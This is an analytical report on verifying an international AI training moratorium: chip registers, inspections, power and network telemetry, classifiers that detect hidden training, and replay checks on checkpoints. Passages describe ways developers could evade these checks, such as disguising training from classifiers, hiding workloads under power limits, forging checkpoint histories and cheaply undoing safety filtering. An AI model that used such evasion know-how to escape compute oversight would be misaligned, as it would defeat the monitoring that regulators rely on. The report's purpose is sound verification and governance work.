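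Anyone who has the weights and the missing data can cheaply undo the filtering by training the model on that data. For the largest protein model, this took at most 2.4 x 10^19 FLOP, or under $80 of computing. O'Brien and colleagues describe their language models as resistant to 10,000 steps of such training, over ten times more than earlier safeguards. But Maiwald and colleagues estimate that an attack on that scale would cost less than $100. Both attacks use less than a four-hundredth of the MIRI draft's Monitored Threshold, so nobody would have to report them.

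A model can also use information that was not in its training data. O'Brien and colleagues gave their filtered models passages containing the answers to biothreat-related questions, and the models performed well. The developer of the example run could truthfully declare that it had removed all hazardous virology papers from the training data, then connect the finished model to a search engine that finds those papers.

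## Declaring the facility and inspecting it

Inspectors can check the description of a run only if they know which chips it will use. A facility declaration links the declared compute, code and data to one building that inspectors can visit and one set of chips that they can count and seal.

### The chip register

The November version of the MIRI draft, by Scher and colleagues, requires any group of AI chips with more computing power or memory than 16 H100s to be in a facility that the state has declared to the authority. Chips in different buildings count as one group if they work together on one task or if the links between them carry more than 25 gigabits per second. Three standard eight-chip servers in one building exceed the limit, and the example run's 1,024 chips are 64 times the limit.

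Each state lists these clusters in the register that it updates at least every 90 days. For an exempted run, the authority would want a fuller entry than the draft requires, such as this invented one:

| Declared item | Entry for the example run | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Location | One hall in a named data centre | MIRI draft's register |
| Chip type and number | 1,024 H100s in 128 servers | MIRI draft's register |
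| Serial numbers | 1,024 numbers, listed by server | MIRI draft's register, where numbers are available |
| Connections | 400 gigabits per second for each chip; one slow link to the outside | MIRI draft's register |
| Other work on the cluster | None during the run | The authority may require it under the MIRI draft |
| Power supply | 1.7 megawatts, including cooling | Inferred |
| Owner, operator and cloud provider | A name and a contact for each | Inferred |

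Developers often rent their chips, so there may be no single company that knows everything in the entry. The cloud provider knows the chips' serial numbers but may not know what the run is for, and the developer may never have seen the building. Each company should sign for the information it controls.

Broken chips stay on the register until the authority certifies their destruction. Otherwise a company could report fifty chips as scrap and use them elsewhere. Inspectors may also watch any approved transfer of chips.

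The register tracks chips because secret buildings are hard to find. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) adds that developers can spread training across many small data centres. Timing a chip's responses to servers around the world might eventually verify its location, but anyone who extracted the chip's secret key could fake the responses. Inspectors could start counting chips and setting up cameras immediately.

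### Design information for nuclear plants

States without nuclear weapons already make a similar declaration when they give the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) "design information" about their nuclear plants under safeguards agreements. The IAEA's model text for these agreements, *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (1972), limits the information to the minimum that inspectors need. A state can also ask inspectors to examine especially sensitive plans on its premises.

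One of the questionnaires, *Form N-93 Critical (Sub-Critical) Facilities*, asks for the building's layout, including fences, entrances and the routes nuclear material follows. It also asks for maps of the surroundings, the normal working hours and the names of the responsible officers. A version for data centres could ask for network cable routes instead of nuclear material routes.

The IAEA has moved its deadline for design information earlier. Under a 1976 rule, Code 3.1, states normally had to report a new plant at least 180 days before nuclear material first arrived. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2009), this gave the IAEA too little time to prepare, so in the early 1990s it began asking states to report a plant as soon as they decided to build it. Iran had not accepted the change when it built its enrichment plants at Natanz. The IAEA reported in June 2003 that Iran had first declared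 them that February, when the smaller one was nearly complete.

The MIRI draft has no such rule for data centres. An authority could first learn of a new site from a chip transfer notice, 14 days before the chips arrive. That is less than a tenth of the time that proved too short for the IAEA. The authority could withhold approval until it was ready, but requiring developers to declare the site at the planning stage would be better for everyone, including developers who want to start on time.

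Declaration rules also need to cover converted sites. Draft UK government regulations would require the operator of a repurposed nuclear plant to declare a preliminary design as soon as it decides on the change, the final design at least 200 days before the conversion starts, and later the plant as built. A data centre can switch from running finished models to training new ones with little or no building work, so the decision to switch may be the only early event to report.

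Iran accepted the new Code 3.1 through an exchange of letters and later stopped applying it. In June 2024 the IAEA's Board was still calling on Iran to implement the code, which the Board described as a legal obligation, according to the IAEA (2025). A later Iranian law put inspections in doubt, and the Director General then asked for updated design information as one step towards restarting them, the IAEA (2026) reports. A deadline in the moratorium treaty itself would leave less room for a dispute like the one over Code 3.1, though no wording can force a state to admit inspectors.

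### An inspection of the example run's site

Suppose inspectors arrive a few days before training starts. No draft describes such a visit in detail, so the procedure below is inferred from methods listed by Scher and colleagues and by Scher and Thiergart.

| Step | What it can confirm | What it cannot confirm |
|---|---|---|
| Count and identify chips | Number, type and serial numbers | That the company has no other chips elsewhere |
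| Trace network cables | Connections and the edge of the cluster | What data the cables will carry |
| Seal the servers | That nobody has opened them since | What the chips compute |
| Install cameras | That the chips stay in the hall | What people do by remote login |
| Interview staff | Operator, purpose and other work, if the answers agree | Anything the staff don't know or agree to hide |
| Read the code | The declared training method | That the chips run this code |

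Counting the chips takes time because they are under heat sinks inside the servers. Software can list their serial numbers in seconds, but the host controls that software, so inspectors would want to open the servers and look. At 15 minutes per server, two teams could open all 128 in 16 hours. They would then compare the serial numbers with the manufacturer's records, which should become more reliable over time because the MIRI draft would require new chips to be tracked from the factory onwards.

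Once training has started, opening a server interrupts the run, so inspectors would check a random sample. Suppose the host has removed all 48 chips from six servers, three times the limit for an undeclared site. Over 86 days those chips could perform 1.4 x 10^23 FLOP, more than the draft's cap on post-training. Inspectors who opened 50 of the 128 servers would have a 95% chance of finding at least one of the six empty ones.

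In a common layout for a cluster of this size, 1,024 cables run from the servers to a row of switches, and another 1,024 run from those switches to a second row. Inspectors mainly look for cables that leave the hall. Each cable carries 400 gigabits per second, 16 times the rate at which the draft treats separate chips as one cluster, so a single undeclared cable could add chips outside the hall to the training run.

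Other customers may have chips in the same building. Scher and Thiergart suggest limiting the bandwidth between groups of chips. For example, 128 chips could have fast links to each other but only a slow link to everything else. The slow link could carry a chatbot's answers but not the updates that chips exchange during a large training run. Inspectors need physical access to set this up, but they don't need to see anyone's code.

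A seal shows whether someone has opened a server, but doesn't prevent it. Technicians would have to break some seals to make repairs during the run. At the failure rate of Llama 3's training, which used 16,384 chips, the example run would have a fault every two days, or about 43 in total. Whenever a repair involved opening a server, an inspector would have to watch the repair or reseal the server afterwards, and record the serial number of any new chip. Cameras at the doors and racks would cover the time in between. The IAEA uses over 1,400 cameras and more than 23,000 seals.

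Interviews can reveal things that equipment would not detect, such as a second project under another name. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes interviews as relatively simple and well precedented, but their value depends on how well people can lie. Inspectors should therefore question staff separately about small facts. For example, if the declaration lists the cluster as idle in August but a technician remembers replacing overheated chips that month, the discrepancy needs to be explained.

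Finally, the inspectors read the code and record its fingerprint. The approval form can then link that code to a list of chips and a map of their connections. However, only installed sensors or repeating part of the training could show that the chips run that code.

### Resident inspectors and routine visits

Under the MIRI draft, states accept continuous on-site verification at declared clusters, but the authority decides how to divide the work between people and instruments such as cameras. Permanent inspectors have precedents in ordinary industry. Scher and colleagues note that the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps two resident inspectors at every commercial nuclear power plant, and that American slaughterhouses may not operate without government inspectors on site.

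Staffing one post around the clock takes at least five people on 40-hour weeks. If the United States and China each filled a post, they would need at least ten people to watch 1,024 chips. A more realistic arrangement for a site of this size would be one inspector from each government during working hours, with cameras at night.

Routine visits alone could easily miss a run. If inspectors came every 90 days, when the state updates its register, the example run could start the day after one visit and end before the next. Some visits should therefore coincide with the progress reports at each 10^24 FLOP, and others should come on dates the developer can't predict.

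The United States and the Soviet Union tied inspection rights to the declared size of an activity. Their Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974 limited underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons, and under a protocol of 1990 each side declared the planned size of its larger tests in advance:

| Planned size of the test | What the other side could do |
|---|---|
| More than 35 kilotons | Send inspectors to check the geology of the test site |
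| More than 50 kilotons | Also use seismic stations inside the testing country, and measure the shock wave with a cable buried near the bomb |

According to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, the two countries had never before agreed to share data on their testing programmes. They tried out the measurements at each other's test sites in 1988, and these experiments succeeded, which led to the treaty's ratification in December 1990. The American and Chinese governments could hold similar trials at a volunteer data centre in each country before agreeing to any moratorium.

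The gap between the thresholds also protected against false declarations. To hide a forbidden test of more than 150 kilotons from the on-site measurements, a state would have had to declare 50 or less. Seismic stations abroad would have had a good chance of detecting an understatement of at least a factor of three. The gap in the MIRI draft is wider, because monitoring starts at a hundredth of the size at which the ban applies.

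However, the draft has no further tiers above the ban line, so it does not distinguish between inspecting an exempted run of 2 x 10^24 FLOP and inspecting one fifty times larger. An authority with few inspectors could add its own tiers, with resident inspectors for the largest runs and surprise visits for the rest.

### Challenge inspections and the consensus rule

A declaration can be correct about one site and omit another. The IAEA's Board affirmed in 1992 that inspectors must check whether declarations are complete as well as correct. But the IAEA had limited tools for finding undeclared activities, so a 1997 protocol gave it more information and wider access.

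Undeclared chips could be just as hard to find. Scher and colleagues think intelligence services can probably locate clusters of 10,000 chips, are unsure about clusters of 1,000, and expect real difficulty below 100. A secret copy of the example run's cluster would be in the uncertain range.

A challenge inspection is a visit at short notice to a site suspected of undeclared activity. The MIRI draft sets these rules:

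- Any state in the agreement may request an inspection on the basis of credible information.
- The Executive Council must approve it by consensus.
- The host must give access within 24 hours of the Council's decision. Until then, officials may watch the site and search people and vehicles that leave.
- Both the host and the state that made the request must approve the inspectors.
- Each country has to accept at most 20 inspections a year, unless the Council changes the limit by consensus.

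Twenty-four hours gives an operator little time to hide hardware. The example run's 128 servers weigh about 17 tonnes, and officials could stop the trucks at the gate. But the model's weights fit on a portable drive, and the operator would have plenty of time to send them elsewhere over the network and erase the originals. A challenge inspection could therefore prove that an undeclared cluster exists without showing what it had trained.

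The consensus rule is a serious weakness when the suspected country has a seat on the Council. The initial members are the United States and China, so neither can have a site in the other's territory inspected under this procedure unless the other agrees. The draft does not require a suspected member to abstain. Either member could also shield an ally. The Council would also need consensus to find a violation and call for sanctions, so a member could block those steps too.

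Each government can still gather its own intelligence and raise a formal concern, which the other side must acknowledge within 36 hours and clarify within five days. Inspectors at declared sites can keep working without a new vote. If a state still has credible evidence of a forbidden project, the draft lets it act alone, normally starting with measures such as sanctions and using sabotage or military force only as a last resort. For the two countries that do most frontier AI development, the draft therefore has no compulsory inspection step between raising a concern and using coercion.

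The drafters may have had little choice, since neither power is likely to sign a treaty that lets the other enter its military bases on demand. A refusal would also be informative, and Baker and colleagues note that a treaty can presume a violation when a state won't cooperate, as happens in nuclear non-proliferation. The MIRI draft contains no such presumption. Adding one would give a state more to lose by refusing an inspection, even if inspectors still couldn't enter the building.

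Scher and colleagues modelled their challenge inspections on the Chemical Weapons Convention, but the convention has almost the opposite voting rule. Under the convention, an inspection goes ahead unless three quarters of the council vote against it within 12 hours, and neither the accuser nor the accused votes. On a council of two, nobody would be left to vote against an inspection, so each country could inspect the other on request, up to the annual limit of 20. This would be a better rule for a moratorium, although states may be reluctant to use it. By the end of 2024, no state had requested a challenge inspection under the convention.

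### Espionage, military sites and managed access

Hosts have good reasons to worry about inspections, because inspectors could learn trade secrets, see other customers' work, or attach a device to a server while pretending to check it. Armed forces and intelligence agencies also own clusters above the limit, some of which are not used for AI.

Arms control agreements usually protect sensitive information through managed access, under which the host restricts what inspectors see but must still let them settle the question they came with. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets a host remove sensitive papers, cover equipment, log off computers, and have inspectors choose some rooms at random instead of seeing them all. A host that restricts access must make every reasonable effort to show compliance in another way.

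At the example run's site, staff could turn off screens and cover the labels on other customers' racks. They could also open the servers while inspectors only watched, which would make it hard for an inspector to attach anything. Inspectors could still count chips and trace cables.

The inspectors' equipment could also hide a spying device. Under the 1990 protocol on nuclear tests, the visiting side brought two identical sets of equipment. The host chose one for the measurements and could examine the other. The same procedure would work for cameras in a data centre.

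Host states can also object to particular inspectors. The IAEA needs a state's consent for each inspector it assigns there, and its Board can take up the matter if repeated refusals impede inspections. The consent rule protects states from spies, but a government can misuse it. Iran withdrew its approval of several experienced inspectors, and the Board asked it to reverse the decision. A moratorium could limit how many inspectors a state may reject each year.

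For sensitive sites, the MIRI draft allows more automated monitoring and less physical access for foreign inspectors. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that other countries might see this as unfair. Nuclear agreements make a larger concession by letting a state take nuclear material out of inspection for a permitted military use, such as a submarine reactor. The state must keep the IAEA informed of the material's total quantity and composition, but it doesn't have to reveal anything classified about the activity.

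That would be too lenient for chips, because an operator can switch them from weather forecasting to AI training in minutes. An authority could instead let the armed forces keep their programs secret but require inspection of how the chips are connected. Slow links between small groups of chips would make large-scale training impractical, whatever software the military was running.

Inspectors need enough access to an exempted run to read its code and sample its data. The developer can usually choose where to train, so the authority could reasonably reject any application for a site that its inspectors are not allowed to enter.

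## Checking declared compute against hardware telemetry

Inspectors can count 1,024 chips in a couple of days, but the example run's FLOP total depends on what those chips do over 86 days. To check the total, the authority needs telemetry, meaning measurements taken during the run. The MIRI draft leaves the choice of instruments at declared clusters to the authority, so the options below come from research on verification.

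| Source | Who controls it | Declared figure it tests | What it gives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud billing and usage records | Cloud provider | Number of chips, length of the run | Upper bound on compute |
| Power meter | Authority, if it owns the meter | Dates, chip-hours | Upper bound; a rough estimate if the developer is honest |
| Cooling records | Data centre operator | The power reading | Upper bound |
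| Network tap | Authority and host jointly | Which chips work together, number of training steps | Estimate, if the tokens per step are known |
| Chip counters | Operator's software | Utilisation, type of work | Estimate, if nobody has altered the readings |
| Secure on-chip logs (proposed) | Chip hardware, read by inspectors | Which model the chips trained | Estimate |

### Cloud billing and usage records

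When a developer rents its chips, the cloud provider has records of how they were used. *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible* (Seferis and Fist, 2026) lists what providers already collect: the hardware each customer booked and for how long, the network traffic between servers and into and out of the cluster, and the energy used. Some providers also record how busy each chip is. Providers don't collect customers' code or training data.

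An invoice for 1,024 H100s over 86 days would confirm two of the four numbers in the hardware formula, the chip count and the duration. At peak speed, those chips could perform 7.5 x 10^24 FLOP in that time. The declared total is lower, at 3 x 10^24, only because the developer applies its own utilisation figure. Erben and colleagues therefore treat provider records as an upper bound on the size of a run, even when the records include traffic data.

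The records are weaker evidence if the developer and the cloud provider belong to the same company. Jurisdiction is another obstacle for a European regulator, since about 75% of data centres are outside Europe. Erben and colleagues suggest a voluntary arrangement in which developers ask their providers for the records as proof of compliance. An authority that grants exemptions can instead require the records as a condition of the exemption.

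Provider records could also reveal a large run that someone has divided into smaller jobs. In Seferis and Fist's method, the provider compares each job with thresholds for total operations, operations per second, and the speed of the links between servers. A job above all three counts as training, and a job above one or two counts as potentially training. The provider then adds up each customer's suspicious jobs, including simultaneous jobs that exchange a lot of data, and flags the customer for inspection if the total is too high.

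For a legal limit of 10^26 operations, Seferis and Fist suggest looking at any job above 10^24. Applying the same ratio to the MIRI draft's Strict Threshold would give 10^22, which is also the draft's Monitored Threshold. However, a single eight-chip server could in theory perform 10^22 operations in about 15 days, so many ordinary customers would count as potentially training. Seferis and Fist also assume that fewer than ten providers can host frontier training. Far more companies could rent out 1,024 chips, and the method works across companies only if they share their reports. Nobody has yet tested the method on real cloud records.

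### Electric power and heat

An H100 is rated at 700 watts. The expected energy use of the example run is therefore:

1,024 chips x 700 watts x 2,064 hours = 1.48 GWh

Including servers and cooling, the 1.7 megawatts in the facility declaration come to about 3.5 GWh over the run. Chips often draw less than their rated power, so the authority should measure the actual draw under supervision in the first days of the run. If the chips draw their rated power, they should use about 0.49 GWh between progress reports, which are due every 10^24 FLOP.

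Electricity records are good for confirming a training run's declared dates. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) reports that an idle A100, an older Nvidia chip, drew 63 to 96 watts. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026), by the same researchers, reports about 370 watts for a busy A100. If the example cluster kept working after its notice of completion, the meter would show it within hours.

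Energy use is a much less reliable measure of the number of operations. Even if the developer is honest, a 5% measurement error would be 74 MWh, enough for 1.5 x 10^23 FLOP at the declared efficiency. An undeclared run of that size would exceed the MIRI draft's cap on post-training.

A dishonest developer has more room, because the energy needed for one operation isn't fixed. It depends on the number format, the values the chip multiplies and the chip's voltage, none of which an outside meter can see. Kimpson and colleagues calculate the largest hidden workload that a perfect meter could not rule out, as a share β of everything the machine could do in the declared format:

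β = min [ h x (r₁ - r₂) / r₃ + b, (1 - h) x γ ]

| Symbol | Meaning | Value for the example |
|---|---|---|
| h | Declared utilisation | 0.40 |
| r₁, r₂ | Highest and lowest energy per declared operation | 2.19 and 1.10 picojoules |
| r₃ | Lowest energy per hidden operation | 0.51 picojoules |
| b | Slack from uncertain idle power | 0.26 |
| γ | Peak speed of the hidden work's number format, relative to the declared one | 2 |

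The first term is the energy limit. The check on metered energy has to allow for honest work with the highest plausible energy use, so declared work that uses less leaves spare energy for hidden work. The second term is the hardware limit, since hidden work can use only the capacity that declared work leaves free.

All the energy values come from A100 chips, so they give only a rough idea for H100s. Using these values, the energy limit is 1.11 times the cluster's capacity of 7.5 x 10^24 operations, and the machine limit is 1.20 times that capacity. The lower limit applies, which is about 8 x 10^24 operations.

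| What the authority knows | Largest undeclared run it cannot rule out |
|---|---|
| Number of chips, length of the run and declared compute | 9 x 10^24 operations |
| The same, plus total energy from a perfect meter | About 8 x 10^24 |
| The same, plus every further restriction in the study | About 4 x 10^23 |

The meter barely improves on counting the chips. If the hidden work used the same 16-bit format as the declared run, the meter would add nothing, because the machine limit of 4.5 x 10^24 operations would apply first. These worst cases assume that several extremes occur together. But Kimpson and colleagues also constructed a schedule that hides at least 41% of capacity at matched energy. On the example cluster, that would be 3.1 x 10^24 operations, about the size of the declared run.

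The further restrictions include letting the verifier repeat the declared work under observed operating conditions, and together they reduce β to 0.059. At that value, a run could still use more than four times the compute allowed by the post-training cap.

Spare capacity is a large part of the problem. At 60% utilisation, the example run would finish in 57 days, and the most a developer could hide would fall to about 4 x 10^24 operations. An authority could reasonably ask why a developer needs 1,024 chips for 86 days if it plans to run them at 40% utilisation.

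Almost all the electricity turns into heat, so the flow and temperature of the cooling water provide a second measurement of the same energy. Comparing the two measurements could reveal a faulty electricity meter, but it can't make energy a better measure of computation.

### Network traffic

During training, the chips regularly combine their results to update the weights. Baker and colleagues describe network taps, devices vetted by both sides that would intercept the data passing between chips and check it against the declared work. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) notes that large-scale training has recognisable communication patterns, which depend on how the developer divides the model and data among the chips.

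A tap could also help check the token count. Suppose the example run processes 2 million tokens in each training step. It needs 5 million steps, one every 1.5 seconds, to get through 10 trillion tokens. If the tap recorded 7 million steps, the developer would have to explain the extra 2 million. Inspectors can't tell from the traffic alone how many tokens go into each step, so they would have to take that figure from the settings files they have already read.

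Such a tap would capture very sensitive data, including updates to the model's weights, so it would have to analyse the traffic on site and report only the result. Baker and colleagues list both the device and the analysis as unfinished research. Simple versions could work with existing chips, but the strongest ones would need redesigned hardware next to each chip.

### Counters on the chips

Nvidia's chips already report their power draw, temperature, clock speeds, memory use and data transfers. In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) read nine such counters once a second without measurably slowing the work. The readings contain no code, data or weights, which makes them attractive for sites with trade secrets.

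Hardware counters could test the declared utilisation, which is the number that billing and electricity records leave most uncertain. But the standard "GPU utilisation" reading measures the share of time a chip is doing any work, so a chip can show nearly 100% while working at 40% of its peak speed. More detailed counters, such as those for activity in the chip's matrix-multiplication units, come closer to the utilisation figure in the compute formula.

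The operator's software reads and reports all of these numbers, so it could falsify them. Rahman and Tajdari say their results depend on hardware that prevents this. For now, counters are better suited to finding honest mistakes, or to cases where the cloud provider runs the monitoring and the developer is only a tenant.

### Telling training from running a finished model

Workload classification uses measurements like these to work out what kind of task a chip is doing. The main distinction is between training a model and running a finished one to produce answers, which is called inference. Inference uses only the prediction step, while training also computes a correction and updates the weights.

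In 2024, Scher and Thiergart thought classification from power readings would probably be difficult against a determined state, though perhaps feasible with temporary access to the code. Four experiments in 2026 have improved the outlook.

| Study | Sensor and data | Overall result | Result against the hardest disguises |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and Tajdari | Chip counters; 1,404 runs on nine GPU models | 98.2% accuracy | 43–87% |
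| Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* | Outside current probe on one H200; 930 ordinary and 680 disguised recordings | 97% accuracy on ordinary recordings | 48–88%, or at least 98% with an extra rule |
| Kimpson and colleagues | Building power meter, simulated | At least 96% of undisguised training runs detected | At least 87% of runs caught within a day |
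| Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* | Outside current probe on one H200; 23.4 hours of recordings | At least 99.9% of training periods flagged | Included in the 99.9% |

In each of five rounds, Rahman and Tajdari invented new disguises for training and then retrained their classifier on them. It learned to recognise every disguise it was trained on. The 43–87% figure is for disguises it had not been trained on, which were designed with knowledge of how an earlier version worked. Training spread over several chips was much easier to spot, and the classifier detected at least 99.6% of it. This result is encouraging for a 1,024-chip run, although their largest machines had eight chips.

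Gargiulo and Kulp clamped a probe around a chip's power cables and measured the current about 10 million times a second for five seconds at a time. They recorded 17 language models and 25 kinds of non-AI work. The weight update produced the clearest signal, a short dip in power, and a rule based on this dip raised the detection rate for the hardest-to-detect disguise to at least 98%. Every disguise they tried cut training speed by 28% to 69%.

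A meter on a building's power supply would be easier to install than a thousand probes. Large training runs alternate between computing and exchanging results, often about once a second, and Kimpson and colleagues built a detector that tracks this rhythm as it drifts. The detector needs a meter that takes at least two readings a second. The most effective disguise they tested kept training undetected in up to 73% of five-minute periods, but few runs went undetected for a whole day. In a small trial, the disguised run required 93% more compute to reach the same result. They simulated the power data because data centre companies don't publish such measurements.

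Kimpson's monitor learned the chip's permitted work and flagged anything else, rather than learning to recognize training. It caught all 188 periods of training hidden among inference, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. At that rate, monitors on every chip in the example cluster would raise about 2,800 false alarms a day. Inspectors would need to combine the signals, for example by responding only when many chips raised an alarm together.

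Exemptions make training detectors less useful, a problem that mostly doesn't arise in these experiments. Any training is a violation at a site with no permission to train, but at the example site a detector that reports training only confirms the declaration. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* acknowledges that where some training is lawful, its method can't by itself tell how large a run is. Kimpson's monitor also began to miss hidden training, without raising any alarm, when the recordings of permitted work contained training, as they would have to for an exempted run. Classification is therefore most useful at the example site before September 1 and after November 25, and at other sites throughout.

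The distinction between training and inference may also become less useful. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that the two may become harder to separate as their computing patterns converge. Reinforcement learning already makes them hard to tell apart, because the model's attempts at problems look like inference. In the hospital group's run, these attempts made up nearly half the compute.

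### The JRC study's cross-check

Since each source has a different weakness, an authority can compare several. Erben and colleagues propose such a comparison for the EU. The regulator would start with the developer's two estimates, one based on hardware and one on the model. It could then make its own estimate from the run's energy use and compare all three with the cloud provider's records. A mismatch of more than tenfold would count as evidence of non-compliance, and the regulator could ask for the numbers behind each estimate.

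Most of this would be easy to introduce in Europe, where the AI Act already requires companies to document their training compute and energy use. But Erben and colleagues admit that comparing a developer's own figures can't detect fraudulent reporting. If the developer of the example run halved both the number of chips and the number of tokens, its two estimates would agree on 1.5 x 10^24 FLOP. A matching energy figure from the same developer would not help detect this. An independent meter reading of 1.5 GWh instead of 0.74 GWh, or an invoice for 1,024 chips instead of 512, would reveal the false report.

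At least one measurement therefore has to come from equipment or records that the developer doesn't control. Some of these comparisons need no margin for error. For example, there is no innocent reason for the number of chips on the invoice to differ from the number in the declaration.

### From Shavit's proposal to working hardware

Much of the work on secure chip logs goes back to Yonadav Shavit's 2023 paper *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* Shavit proposed that AI chips should occasionally store a fingerprint of the model weights they were working on. Inspectors would collect these logs from a sample of chips and repeat parts of the training to check that each fingerprint belonged to a declared run. Governments would also track chips through the supply chain, so that nobody could stockpile chips that don't keep these logs.

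Inspectors could keep the work manageable by sampling. If 48 of the 1,024 chips had spent the 86 days on an undeclared model, inspectors who read the logs of about 60 random chips would have a 95% chance of finding at least one of the 48. Inspectors could also use the logs to distinguish two training runs on the same cluster, which an authority needs to do at an exempted site and cannot do with a power meter.

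Some of the technology for these checks already exists. Baker and colleagues note that certain chip security features are common, including secure boot, which lets a chip start only with approved software, and confidential computing, which protects data while the chip is using it. Rahman and Tajdari list what trustworthy counters still need: a way to read them that the operator can't alter, a signature on every reading, and proof that the monitoring software is genuine.

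No chip maker offers the complete package as of late 2026. Kimpson and colleagues wrote in November that tamper-resistant readings and verified monitoring firmware do not yet exist. FlexHEG, a design for a secure processor that would sit beside an AI chip and check its work, was still at an early stage in April, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*. In 2024, Scher and Thiergart thought one version could be ready in less than two years and then fitted to existing chips. That now looks optimistic. The delay is probably due as much to a lack of demand as to the engineering, since no law requires such a device.

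Even if the hardware were finished, an American or Chinese inspector would have to trust that the other country's suppliers had not built a secret weakness into the chip. Older chips without the right protections might need replacing. A run that starts in September 2027 would therefore have to rely on outside meters, provider records and inspectors.

### Missile telemetry under START I

The United States and the Soviet Union faced a similar problem with missile tests. During a test, a missile radioed measurements such as acceleration and fuel use to its engineers, and the other side could learn much about the missile by listening. The SALT II treaty of 1979 banned encryption of these signals only where it impeded verification, and the two governments argued for years about what that meant.

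START I, signed in 1991, was much clearer. With limited exceptions, it required each side to broadcast the measurements from its long-range missile tests without encryption. Each side also had to hand over recordings afterwards and the information needed to interpret them. Each government could then compare the other's recordings with what its own antennas had picked up.

An exemption could copy all three duties. The developer would leave agreed measurements unencrypted for the authority, hand over the full record after the run, and explain which meter measured which servers. The authority's own meter would replace the antennas that picked up missile signals. One weakness in the comparison is that the other side could receive those signals from outside the country, while a data centre's measurements stay on its own cables unless the host lets someone install a sensor.

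New START, the 2010 successor treaty, cut the exchange to at most five launches a year, partly because it no longer limited the weight a missile could carry, which the telemetry had helped to check. The authority could likewise limit detailed power readings at the example site to what it needs to check a declared figure, by collecting them during the run and deleting them once it has accepted the closing report.

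## Checking a declared run by recomputing parts of it

Meters and chip counters can show how heavily the example run's 1,024 chips were used, but not which calculation they performed. The authority can check the calculation by repeating parts of it. It picks a few of the developer's checkpoints at random, repeats the training from each one to the checkpoint that follows it on hardware it trusts, then compares the resulting weights with those the developer declared.

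*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for international AI agreements. Three of them, including the MIRI draft, would have verifiers re-run declared work. The procedure below comes from research papers.

### A replay of the example run

Suppose the developer divides the run's 5 million training steps into 10,000 segments of 500 steps. Each segment covers a billion tokens and takes about 12 minutes. The check could work as follows:

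1. Commitment: before training, the developer files fingerprints of its code, settings and data. At the end of each segment, it files a fingerprint of the checkpoint.
2. Random choice: the authority draws segment numbers only after it has the fingerprints. If the developer knew the numbers earlier, it could do honest work on those segments alone.
3. Replay: the developer produces the starting checkpoint and data for each chosen segment. The authority checks them against the fingerprints and runs the 500 steps again.
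4. Comparison: the authority accepts the segment if its weights are close enough to the declared ones.
5. Dispute: if they aren't, the authority repeats the replay on other chips. The two sides then look for the exact point where their results diverged.

If 5% of the segments are false, replaying 60 randomly chosen segments gives the authority about a 95% chance of catching at least one false segment, by the same formula as for sampling documents. Those 60 segments are 0.6% of the run, or 1.8 x 10^22 FLOP, which the authority could replay in about four days on 128 H100s. It could also replay 20 segments at each progress report, which would give it a 64% chance of catching a false segment in the first month.

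Smaller falsehoods are much harder to catch. If 1% of the segments are false, 60 checks have a 45% chance of finding one, and if only one segment is false, the chance is 0.6%. One segment can hold a billion tokens, over three times as much as the biology text that O'Brien and colleagues used to try to restore filtered knowledge.

Storage is a larger burden than computation. A checkpoint must include the optimiser's running averages as well as the weights if training is to resume from it. With the common Adam optimiser, the averages take up twice as much space as the weights (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, *Verde*, 2025). At 32 bits per number, each checkpoint of the example model would be 600 gigabytes, and all 10,000 would fill about 300 hard drives of 20 terabytes each.

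A developer who kept only every hundredth checkpoint could recreate any other by retraining from the nearest earlier one it had saved. But it would have to repeat about 50 segments on average to reach each checkpoint the authority chose, so 60 checks would take about 30% of the original run's compute.

### Forged histories

A matching replay shows that the declared code and data lead from one checkpoint to the next, but the developer may still have obtained the model another way. For example, if it trained a model in secret, declared the finished weights as its random starting point, and then trained honestly from there, every segment would replay correctly.

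Early protocols were weak against such forgeries. In 2021, Jia and colleagues proposed proof-of-learning, a way for a developer to prove that it had trained a model and therefore owned it. The developer logged its checkpoints and the order of its data, and a verifier repeated the segments with the largest weight changes. The protocol only had to stop forgers who used less computation than the original training, but a developer hiding a forbidden run might be willing to use more. Later researchers also found forgeries that needed little computation, which worked partly because the verifier had to accept approximate matches.

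*Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) sets a harder goal, which it calls proof of training data. The developer must show which data produced the model, and the proof must be reliable even if the developer can use more computation than the original run did.

The main defence against forgery is to stop the developer from choosing the starting weights or the order of the data. The developer calculates a fingerprint of every document and combines the fingerprints into a number called a seed. A public program then uses the seed to generate the starting weights and shuffle the data. Changing one letter in one document changes the seed, which changes the starting weights and the whole order. A forger therefore can't design data to steer the model towards chosen weights, because it doesn't know what the weights will be when each document comes up. A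 developer who trains in stages, with specialised data last, would need a new seed for each stage.

Choi and colleagues also found that a model predicts text especially well just after training on it, and that this advantage then fades. A checkpoint is probably fake if it shows no such advantage on the data the developer declared for the preceding segment. This test needs no retraining, so a verifier can apply it to every segment. The table shows which checks work against which forgeries.

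| Forgery | What the developer does | What exposes it |
|---|---|---|
| False start | Declares a trained model as the starting weights | Seed |
| Designed data | Creates or reorders data to reach chosen weights | Seed |
| Gluing | Joins the checkpoints of two different runs | A jump in the weights; no memory of earlier data |
| Interpolation | Invents checkpoints between two real ones | Memory test |
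| Addition | Trains on undeclared data as well | Replay |
| Subtraction | Skips some of the declared data | Memory test, then replay |

The main experiments used GPT-2, a language model with 124 million weights, trained on 8.8 billion tokens. Replay detected the addition of 5% computer code to a single segment. The memory effect also appeared in models with up to a billion weights and was clearer in the larger ones. With 1% of the data, the new tests used about 1.3% as much compute as the original training.

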